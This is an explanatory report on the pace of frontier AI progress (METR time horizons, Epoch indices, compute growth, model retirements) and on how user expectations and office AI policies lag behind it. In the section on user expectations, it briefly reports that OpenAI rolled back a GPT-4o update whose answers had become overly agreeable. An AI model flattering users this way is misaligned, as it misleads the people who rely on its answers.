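# How fast frontier AI changes, and how far user expectations and institutional norms lag behind

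## What changes, what lags, and what counts as a lag

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same general-purpose model can draft a letter, write a computer program and answer a question about chemistry, whereas older AI programs did a single job, such as ranking search results. The models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are the best-known examples of frontier models. Better models arrive within months, while people tend to take years to revise their beliefs about AI, and institutions change their rules no faster. Some observers think this mismatch is dangerous, some see it as healthy caution toward an unproven technology, and some think the speed of the technology is exaggerated.

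Ruth is an invented government office worker, though the products and policies around her are real. She last tried a chatbot in February 2025, using ChatGPT's free plan, which then offered GPT-4o up to a usage limit. It shortened a memo well but added a reference that did not exist, and she hasn't used it since. Her office adopted an AI policy later that year. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that free users moved to GPT-5 in August 2025 and, by October 2026, to GPT-6 Luna. In September 2026, OpenAI also began offering some paying customers "dots", always-on assistants with their own cloud computer that keep working between conversations.

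### How developers make, release and replace a model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes how developers build a model in stages. They first gather and clean an enormous collection of text, images and code. In the next stage, pretraining, they run this material through a neural network, a web of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, or "weights". Each time the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make that mistake less likely. Doing this over billions or trillions of examples takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet a good assistant.

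Further training turns it into one. Developers show the model examples of good work in a given field, and they use reinforcement learning, which shifts the model's weights toward outputs that score well. The score may reflect the preferences of human raters or come from a check with a definite answer, such as whether a mathematical result is correct. Training with such checks has helped to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have been common since late 2024. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them.

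A model such as GPT-5 is only one part of a product such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Developers can also withhold a finished model or restrict who uses it. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against general release for Claude Mythos Preview because of the large increase in its capabilities, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. In June Anthropic released its next model in two versions with the same weights: Claude Fable 5 for general access, with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Part of the frontier can therefore be unavailable to the public, so any claim that people are "behind" has to specify what they are behind. How far behind Ruth is depends on whether the comparison is with the best model in existence, the best one on sale, or the one she would get for free tomorrow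 morning.

Developers replace frontier models fairly soon after releasing them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists models as active, legacy (no more updates), deprecated (still working, but with a named replacement and a retirement date) or retired (requests fail). Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026), it says it retires models because keeping them open to the public is costly and complex. It concedes that retirement hurts users who value a particular model and limits research.

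### Capability, benchmarks and agents

Capability means what a model can do under good test conditions, rather than what users get in practice. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives the example of an athlete who can jump two metres. Anyone who knows this can predict that the athlete will fail at three metres. A single performance is a much poorer guide. Ruth did what most people would and drew a conclusion about capability from two performances, a good memo and a bad reference.

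Researchers mostly estimate capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models can be compared. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified of programming problems. Benchmarks have known weaknesses. The questions may have leaked into the training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization. Once every leading model scores near the top, the benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes them. Good results also do not reliably predict usefulness in real work, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". They cite a study in which an AI system wrote working code that still needed a lot of human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before anyone could use it in a real project. An office worker may therefore be right that a model saved her no time, even if it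 scored 90% on a benchmark.

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Some authors apply it to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while others reserve it for systems with tools, planning or control over the sequence of steps, as *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) documents. Here, "agent" means an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human input. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) contrasts a language model, which can describe an investment strategy, with an agent, which can place the trades.

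That paper breaks the difference into autonomy (how far the system works without outside direction), goal complexity (how well it can split a large aim into steps and adapt over a long period) and action space (what its tools let it do). These three can vary separately. Autonomy depends on how someone sets the system up, so a very capable model may have little autonomy if a person must approve each action. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) therefore separates autonomy from capability, though it notes that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks.

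*ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, distinguishes them from chatbots, which it says lack tools and lasting memory. But ChatGPT had a memory feature in 2024, and from April 2025 its paying users had reasoning models that could search the web and run code, so that distinction has blurred. In practice, it's more useful to ask who takes the next step. A person using a chatbot reads the answer and acts on it, while a person using an agent sets a goal and may see nothing until the work is done.

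### What users expect

An expectation is a belief about an AI system that a person relies on when deciding whether and how to use it. The most obvious expectations are about what the system can do. For example, Ruth believes that AI can tidy up a paragraph but can't be trusted with a citation.

People also have expectations about how a system will behave, including its tone, its willingness to disagree, and how readily it refuses requests. These expectations can become outdated even when people know exactly which model they are using, because a model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. In April 2025, OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o because its answers had become overly agreeable. In August 2025, it made GPT-5's manner warmer, days after launch. In January 2026, it made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, according to OpenAI's *Model release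 notes* (2026).

People also expect, usually without noticing, that a system will still exist next year. A word processor bought in one year generally opens the next. But the version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 dated 19 February 2025 stopped working on Anthropic's own platforms on 19 February 2026. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when GPT-5 arrived, then brought it back after some paying users asked for more time to move their work. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, though software developers could still reach it through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) records that the GPT-5.1 models had also gone from ChatGPT by 11 March.

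### What institutions expect of their members

A norm is a shared standard, written or unwritten, for how people in an institution ought to act. Formal rules are the easiest norms to study because they have dates. The Georgia Technology Authority's *Generative AI Responsible Use* (2025), which took effect for executive agencies of the US state of Georgia on 1 July 2025, can stand in for the policy in Ruth's office. It requires a review of all AI-generated content by qualified staff before any official use, and a label that gives the tool, a summary of the prompt and the reviewer's name. Staff may not enter personal data into the tools unless the authority formally approves.

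Professional standards are a profession's own idea of competent work, such as how closely an accountant should check a junior's figures before signing. Formal rules often rely on them. Georgia's policy defines a qualified reviewer as the subject-matter employee who would have been responsible for the content without the AI tool, and largely leaves that person to judge what a proper review involves. If the profession's idea of adequate checking is out of date, so is the rule, even though its wording hasn't changed.

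Informal customs, meaning what colleagues actually do and tolerate, can change well before the formal rules do. Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, reported a vendor's survey in which two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using AI tools that their employers had banned. A vendor's survey is weak evidence for the exact share, but this one illustrates the gap between custom and rule.

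### Lag in time and gap in level

A belief about AI can be behind in two ways, which people often confuse. The lag in time is the age of the technology the belief fits. Ruth's beliefs fit a model from February 2025, so in December 2026 her expectation lag is about 22 months. The gap in level is how wrong the belief is now, measured on some scale of capability.

Suppose that scale is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need for it. Write C(t) for the true level at date t and B for the level a person believes in. The lag L is the number that satisfies

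C(t − L) = B,

and the gap is C(t) − B. If the true level doubles every d months, the two are linked by

C(t) / B = 2^(L/d).

The doubling times below are illustrative, since measured rates differ from test to test. If task length doubles once a year, Ruth's 22-month-old estimate is too low by a factor of about 3.6. If it doubles every six months, the factor is nearly 13. If nothing had improved since she last looked, she would have no gap, however long she stayed away.

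A second person reads the news and always stays exactly one year behind. If the level doubles every six months, this reader always underestimates it by a factor of four. The absolute gap keeps widening, even though the reader learns as fast as the technology improves. Ruth, who has stopped looking, falls another month behind every month. A person can also overestimate the technology by believing it has reached a level that no model has reached yet, in which case the gap is negative.

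Expert statements also go out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, wrote that most experts agreed AI could not do mathematics that requires novel insight. AI systems have since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, so anyone who repeats that claim today is describing AI as it was in 2025.

Norms are harder to measure because a rule isn't true or false. Norm lag can be defined as the time by which a rule or custom trails the technology it is meant to govern. It is measured from the date of the technology that the rule's wording suits, which may be earlier than the date of the document. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2025) issued *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* in October 2025 to replace an interim version. The guidance describes tools that let a person "enter a question or instruction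 and get AI-generated answers". This wording describes chatbots and was accurate for most of what staff would meet, but agents for writing software were already on sale by then.

The gap in level for a norm is then the share of present uses for which it gives no usable instruction, or the wrong one. Suppose Ruth's office, working under the Georgia policy, uses a dot. Someone gives it a goal on Monday, and by Thursday it has rearranged a calendar, sorted a shared mailbox and updated a spreadsheet several hundred times. It is unclear which piece of "content" the qualified employee should review, or which prompt goes on the label. The policy never mentions agents. The closest it comes is a ban on letting AI publish autonomously to websites, emails or social media, which covers some of what an agent might do but not the changes to the calendar or the spreadsheet. The policy also directs agencies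 to consult the state's AI office about novel or ambiguous uses, so they can get guidance on agents without a redraft. And a rule can be old without lagging. The policy's restriction on personal data arguably matters more for an agent with access to a mailbox than for a chatbot that sees only what Ruth types.

### Why one person can expect too little and too much

Models do some hard things very well and fail at some easy ones, so a single rising line doesn't describe their capability accurately. Researchers call this pattern "jagged". *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, an October 2026 study of small neural networks, traces the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and uses "jagged competence" to mean strong performance combined with failures on particular inputs.

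*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains why uneven performance is awkward for users. They can't tell at the outset which tasks the AI does badly, so the value they get depends on finding the tasks it does reliably as well as on its average quality. The paper cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants, in which AI help improved work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects findings of other kinds of unevenness: a larger model can do worse than a smaller one on certain tests, and extra computation spent on reasoning can lower accuracy.

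In people, one skill is decent evidence of another. A colleague who writes a clear legal analysis can presumably count the people in a photograph, and if she can't, she will probably notice and ask for help. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that AI systems lack some of the abilities behind this, particularly monitoring their own performance and correcting course, and that human intuitions about how AI behaviour carries over from task to task are therefore badly wrong.

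Ruth can easily underestimate and overestimate AI in the same afternoon. Remembering the invented reference, she assumes that AI is useless for anything exact and doesn't ask it to write and test a small program that would save her a week. Impressed by how well it writes, she assumes that it knows every subject equally well and accepts what it tells her about daily life in Ethiopia. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. If she then reads that software agents are improving fast, she may expect a robot to clean her kitchen soon. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites the 2026 AI Index, an annual compilation from Stanford University, which puts robots' success rate on real household tasks at 12%. Newer models may have closed some of these gaps, but judging AI's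 ability at one task by its ability at another is a mistake whichever gaps remain.

This also means that a person's beliefs about AI need not all match the same date. Ruth's may be two years out of date on programming and about right on housework, while she expects models to know more about Ethiopia than any existing model does. An average over the three would describe none of them, so it is best to state a lag for one kind of task at a time.

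### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Benchmarks and release records show how fast the technology moves, subject to the evaluation gap. Theories of learning and organisation offer reasons for a lag, which then need testing. Forecasting records come closest to measuring expectations directly, because they pair a dated prediction with a dated outcome, but forecasters are not typical of the public. Surveys reach people more like Ruth and record what they say they believe, though the questions are often out of date. Experiments can isolate a cause, for instance by testing whether people misjudge steep growth even when shown the figures, but the setting is artificial. Usage logs show what people do when a model changes, but their beliefs have to be inferred. Case studies of courts, universities or regulators trace a norm from the first problem to the revised rule, but do not establish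 how typical the case is.

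## Tests and indices of how fast capabilities improve

To work out how far a person's beliefs have fallen behind, we need a measure of what models could do at each date. The two most discussed measures come from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. METR estimates the length of software tasks a model can finish, while Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. Both measures show rapid improvement that sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The newest models are hard to measure with either one because sufficiently difficult tasks are running short.

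### How METR computes a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which uses 170 tasks that a computer can score, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the shell script out of four file names, one of the shortest tasks, takes a person three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours.

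To set those lengths, METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. It collected more than 800 attempts totalling about 2,500 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human timings.

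Next, an AI model attempts each task about eight times, inside a program that gives it tools. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often as the tasks get longer, and the researchers fit a curve to that decline:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and researchers choose h and β to fit the curve to the model's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer.

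The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β), which in the 2025 data was between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, for example, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. If its 80% horizon was exactly a fifth of that, the curve implies that o3 would succeed on 80% of 22-minute tasks, 88% of 11-minute tasks and 12% of 18-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, and the data don't support extending the curve that far, since measuring such high reliability would take many more very short tasks.

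Finally, the researchers plot each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. From then until early 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

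METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements, explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and that AI agents typically finish several times faster than a person would. People often misread the figure as the time an AI works alone. The 50% success rate at the horizon is also an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Its users could have got very different impressions depending on which tasks they tried.

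It also matters that the people METR timed were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day of a job. When Kwa and colleagues tested real fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the AI models' success rates fitted the contractors' times. At that ratio, o3's 110 minutes would correspond to about 6 to 22 minutes of work by someone who knew the code well.

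### How fast the horizon has grown

In January 2026, METR released a revised set of 228 tasks and used it to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 models. Of these tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original set. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives doubling times on both sets. The last column converts the doubling times from the revised set into growth per year.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
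|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The common claims that AI "doubles every seven months" and "doubles every four months" can both be right, for different starting dates. The 196-day figure differs slightly from the original 207 days because METR had added newer models. The two figures in the top row agree partly because both use the old estimates for the earliest models.

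Ruth's beliefs are 22 months old, so her estimate would be too low by a factor of about 9 with a 207-day doubling time, or about 35 with a 131-day doubling time. These factors apply to self-contained software tasks, which are not her usual work.

The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval of 107 to 161. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and regards the new set as better overall. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks.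 They also rated their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate.

The data are weakest for long tasks. METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Its figure for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, was about 5.3 hours, with an interval from 2.8 to 12.2 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

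These doubts affect the individual horizons more than the trend. If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, and the whole line shifts without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best engineers, those tasks would look shorter than they should and the line would be too flat, but this possible bias remains untested.

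Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same improvement in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but their result suggests that part of the early growth reflected little improvement, and that the later doublings, beyond half an hour, represent more improvement than the exponential trend implies.

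### How an index puts many benchmarks on one scale

METR's tasks come almost entirely from computing. An index can draw on many more kinds of test, but it needs a way to compare models that took different tests.

Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and model B scores 40% on a hard one. Neither took the other's test, so the scores don't show which model is better. Now suppose a third model scores 70% on the easy test and 10% on the hard one. The size of A's and B's leads over this third model shows how they compare. Examiners use the same idea, known as item response theory, to compare pupils who sat different exams.

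Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out a standard version, which it used to build an index from several mathematics benchmarks:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer estimates all of these together from the full record of right and wrong answers. If we treat each test in the example as a single question with a = 1, A's ability is 1.35 units above the third model's, and B's is 1.79 units above it. B therefore comes out slightly better than A, even though its raw score is less than half of A's.

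METR's curve has the same form, except that METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans instead of estimating it from the models' answers. A time horizon is therefore expressed in minutes and hours, while an index has no natural unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index, the best-known index of this kind, uses a scale that sets Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two numbers are arbitrary, so they don't mean that GPT-5 is "15% more capable", just as a day at 30 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as one at 15. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a tradeoff of combining many benchmarks, which makes the index broader but harder to interpret. Epoch has since changed its statistical method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

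### Whether progress has sped up

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether the apparent acceleration in AI scores reflected a real change of pace or a few high scores that occurred by chance at the end of the data. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index described above, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. The simplest curve was a single straight line, meaning steady progress. Others bent upward by varying amounts, and the most extreme reached infinity on a definite date. Because METR's horizon was entered as a logarithm, a straight line there means that the horizon doubles at a steady rate, and an upward bend means that the doubling time is shrinking.

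Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated the process. This penalizes a curve that matches past results only because it is flexible.

On three of the four measures, a single straight line did worse than the alternatives. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise rate.

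WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent training at this sort of setup. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

The other three measures all lean heavily on mathematics and programming, so they are not independent confirmations. Computers can check answers in these fields, and reinforcement learning works best when answers can be checked this way. Training may therefore have improved the most easily tested skills more than others, a possibility Epoch itself raises. Epoch also points out that "reasoning models" is shorthand for several changes that arrived within months of each other, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computation spent on each answer. The study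 gives good evidence of faster progress in mathematics and programming from 2024 on, but the evidence for any speed-up in tasks such as drafting policy or advising a client is much weaker.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR reported a further speed-up at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after eleven weeks of work inside the company. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

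The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which includes models the company hasn't released. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it pooled models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR puts the speedup at "around twice", but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

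METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can examine the benchmark trend but can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it did so to avoid helping other developers. METR disclosed the removals and listed what it had seen but could not describe.

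The benchmark trend alone can be read in other ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI), accepts METR's conclusion. He concedes that one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well.

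Another objection concerns the cause of the speed-up. After METR's report came out, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short notes, that the industry's 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. If each company sped up once, about a year apart, Anthropic may have made the same gain from large-scale training of reasoning models, only later. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 jump, because the agents of that time weren't good enough.

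This reading would also help explain the pooled figure of 1.4, since a pooled baseline already includes OpenAI's faster period. However, METR saw internal evidence about causes that nostalgebraist did not. The speed-up in Anthropic's scores looks real, though its size is uncertain. How much AI contributed to it is a judgement that outsiders cannot confirm for now.

### What "twice as fast" means

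AP (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR makes a narrower claim about well-specified tasks, and is uncertain how performance on them relates to wider usefulness.

The number of index points gained per year doubled. dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have been about 15. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic's models therefore gained about as much as they would have in two years at the old rate. The models did not become twice as good, and people using them did not necessarily work twice as fast.

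Users can accurately report different amounts of improvement in the same model, because what they notice depends on how hard their tasks are for it. On the scale behind an index, a gain of one unit raises a model's chance of success from 50% to 73% on a question at the edge of its ability, but only from 95% to 98% on an easy question and from 1% to just under 3% on a very hard one. Somebody whose tasks were borderline last year could find the model much more useful. Somebody who uses it to tidy up memos, or whose problem is still far out of reach, would see almost no difference.

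If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it may have sped up improvements in methods by more than that, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report. Models improve through both more training compute and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. For total progress to double from two units to four while compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so their pace must triple. Cotra puts this factor at roughly 2 to 3.

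New methods in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays on its earlier trend, researchers' effective labour has to rise by the square of that factor of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Informal reports from Anthropic staff average about 12 times.

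The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. With the pooled figure of 1.4 instead of 2, the same steps give a 1.8-fold increase in the pace of better methods, and only about a 3-fold increase in labour before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra also assumes that AI caused the speed-up, which nostalgebraist questions. Self-reports are weak support because people can misjudge how much a tool is helping them.

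### When the tests run out

Kwa and colleagues noted in 2025 that individual benchmarks saturate faster and faster, and METR's own tasks soon saturated too. When METR released a revised set of tasks in January 2026, it acknowledged that the latest models failed relatively few of them. By May it had to add a warning about measurements above 16 hours.

Saturation distorts estimates of how fast models improve, as well as how capable they are. Only the few questions that some of the newest models still fail can separate those models on an index, so a handful of badly written problems can shift the result. A large advance can also look small because scores have little room left to rise. METR mentions the growing saturation of Anthropic's benchmarks among the limits of its assessment.

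Replacing a saturated test is slow, particularly for METR, whose method requires timing people on the tasks. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work, more than METR collected for its entire original study. At a doubling time of four months, a new set of tasks with a ceiling four times as high would keep the test useful for eight more months.

METR published its next attempt, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The full title also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports METR's main results: models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon keeps doubling roughly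 every 3.6 months.

Models did less well on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is ordinary work for METR's staff and can take much less than a week, so the failures had more to do with judgement and the lack of an automatic check on the answer than with the length of the tasks.

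### Benchmarks against real work

METR also reports evidence of the evaluation gap, with agents doing substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole than when a program checks it. It warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, since most jobs involve dealing with other people and have goals that no program can score.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the most forceful case against the benchmark charts. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish data on how their models perform on real tasks inside the companies. Naam compared the lengths of internal tasks at which models succeed 80% of the time with METR-style horizons he extrapolated from the same models' index scores. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal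 horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the charts suggest.

Some of that gap comes from the comparison itself. METR never measured those horizons, so the extrapolation adds its own error. METR also counts the hours a newcomer would need, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. If the companies count an experienced employee's hours, that could account for a good part of a 33-fold difference. Naam considers another objection, that some real tasks are impossible. If nobody could do a fifth of the tasks at every length, even a perfect model would barely reach an 80% threshold. But if the internal horizons really are growing more slowly, none of these points is enough to explain it, because a fixed difference in how people count hours would not change the doubling time. A few months of data from one company are not yet enough to tell whether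 growth is slower.

How fast AI seems to improve also depends on the pass mark. Suppose a manager asks only whether each piece of a model's work is good enough to use. If one model gets 60% of the way to her standard and its successor gets 80%, both fail, and she sees no progress between them. If a later model meets her standard, she will see AI go from useless to useful in a single release.

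## Compute, cost, release schedules and ways of deploying models

Models improve mainly because developers use more computing power and find better methods. How soon a better model reaches somebody like Ruth also depends on its price, how long it stays on sale and whether the developer releases it.

### The growth of computing power

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5 times a year. In 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, it grew about sixfold, mostly through sales of Nvidia's new H100 chip. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

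In November Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published a figure that seems hard to square with this one. Li estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year. ("Inference" means running a finished model, as opposed to training it.)

Li counted all chips sold to date, while the October figure covers only new sales, but this explains little of the difference. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, from 1 to 2.5 to 6.25, the running total goes from 1 to 3.5 to 9.75, growing faster than sales at first and then slowing toward the same rate. The real figures fit this pattern. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that total capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Li found that it grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, measured in raw arithmetic.

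The remaining factor of about 1.8, from 2.6 to 4.6, comes from how well newer chips run models. A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights and the record of the conversation so far from memory, and its arithmetic units often wait for this data. A new chip with more and faster memory can therefore serve many more agents even if its arithmetic is only somewhat faster. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give this as the reason Epoch AI built a separate index of inference performance.

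In an earlier issue of the same newsletter, Stewart (2026) reported Li's estimate that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents on frontier models at once. Running around the clock, these agents would work as many hours a week as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. With cheaper models, the number of agents approaches 2 billion. These are hardware limits, and nobody knows whether there will be demand for that many agents.

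Developers have increased the compute they put into single models faster than chip sales have grown. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers use more chips at once, train for longer and buy better chips, but most of the increase comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023, which together give roughly fivefold growth (3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5). According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

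### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means better methods that give the same capability for less compute. It is hard to measure because developers usually change their methods and increase their compute at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, separated the two with the statistical approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's capability score C depends on its training compute F like this:

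C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much a given increase in compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods.

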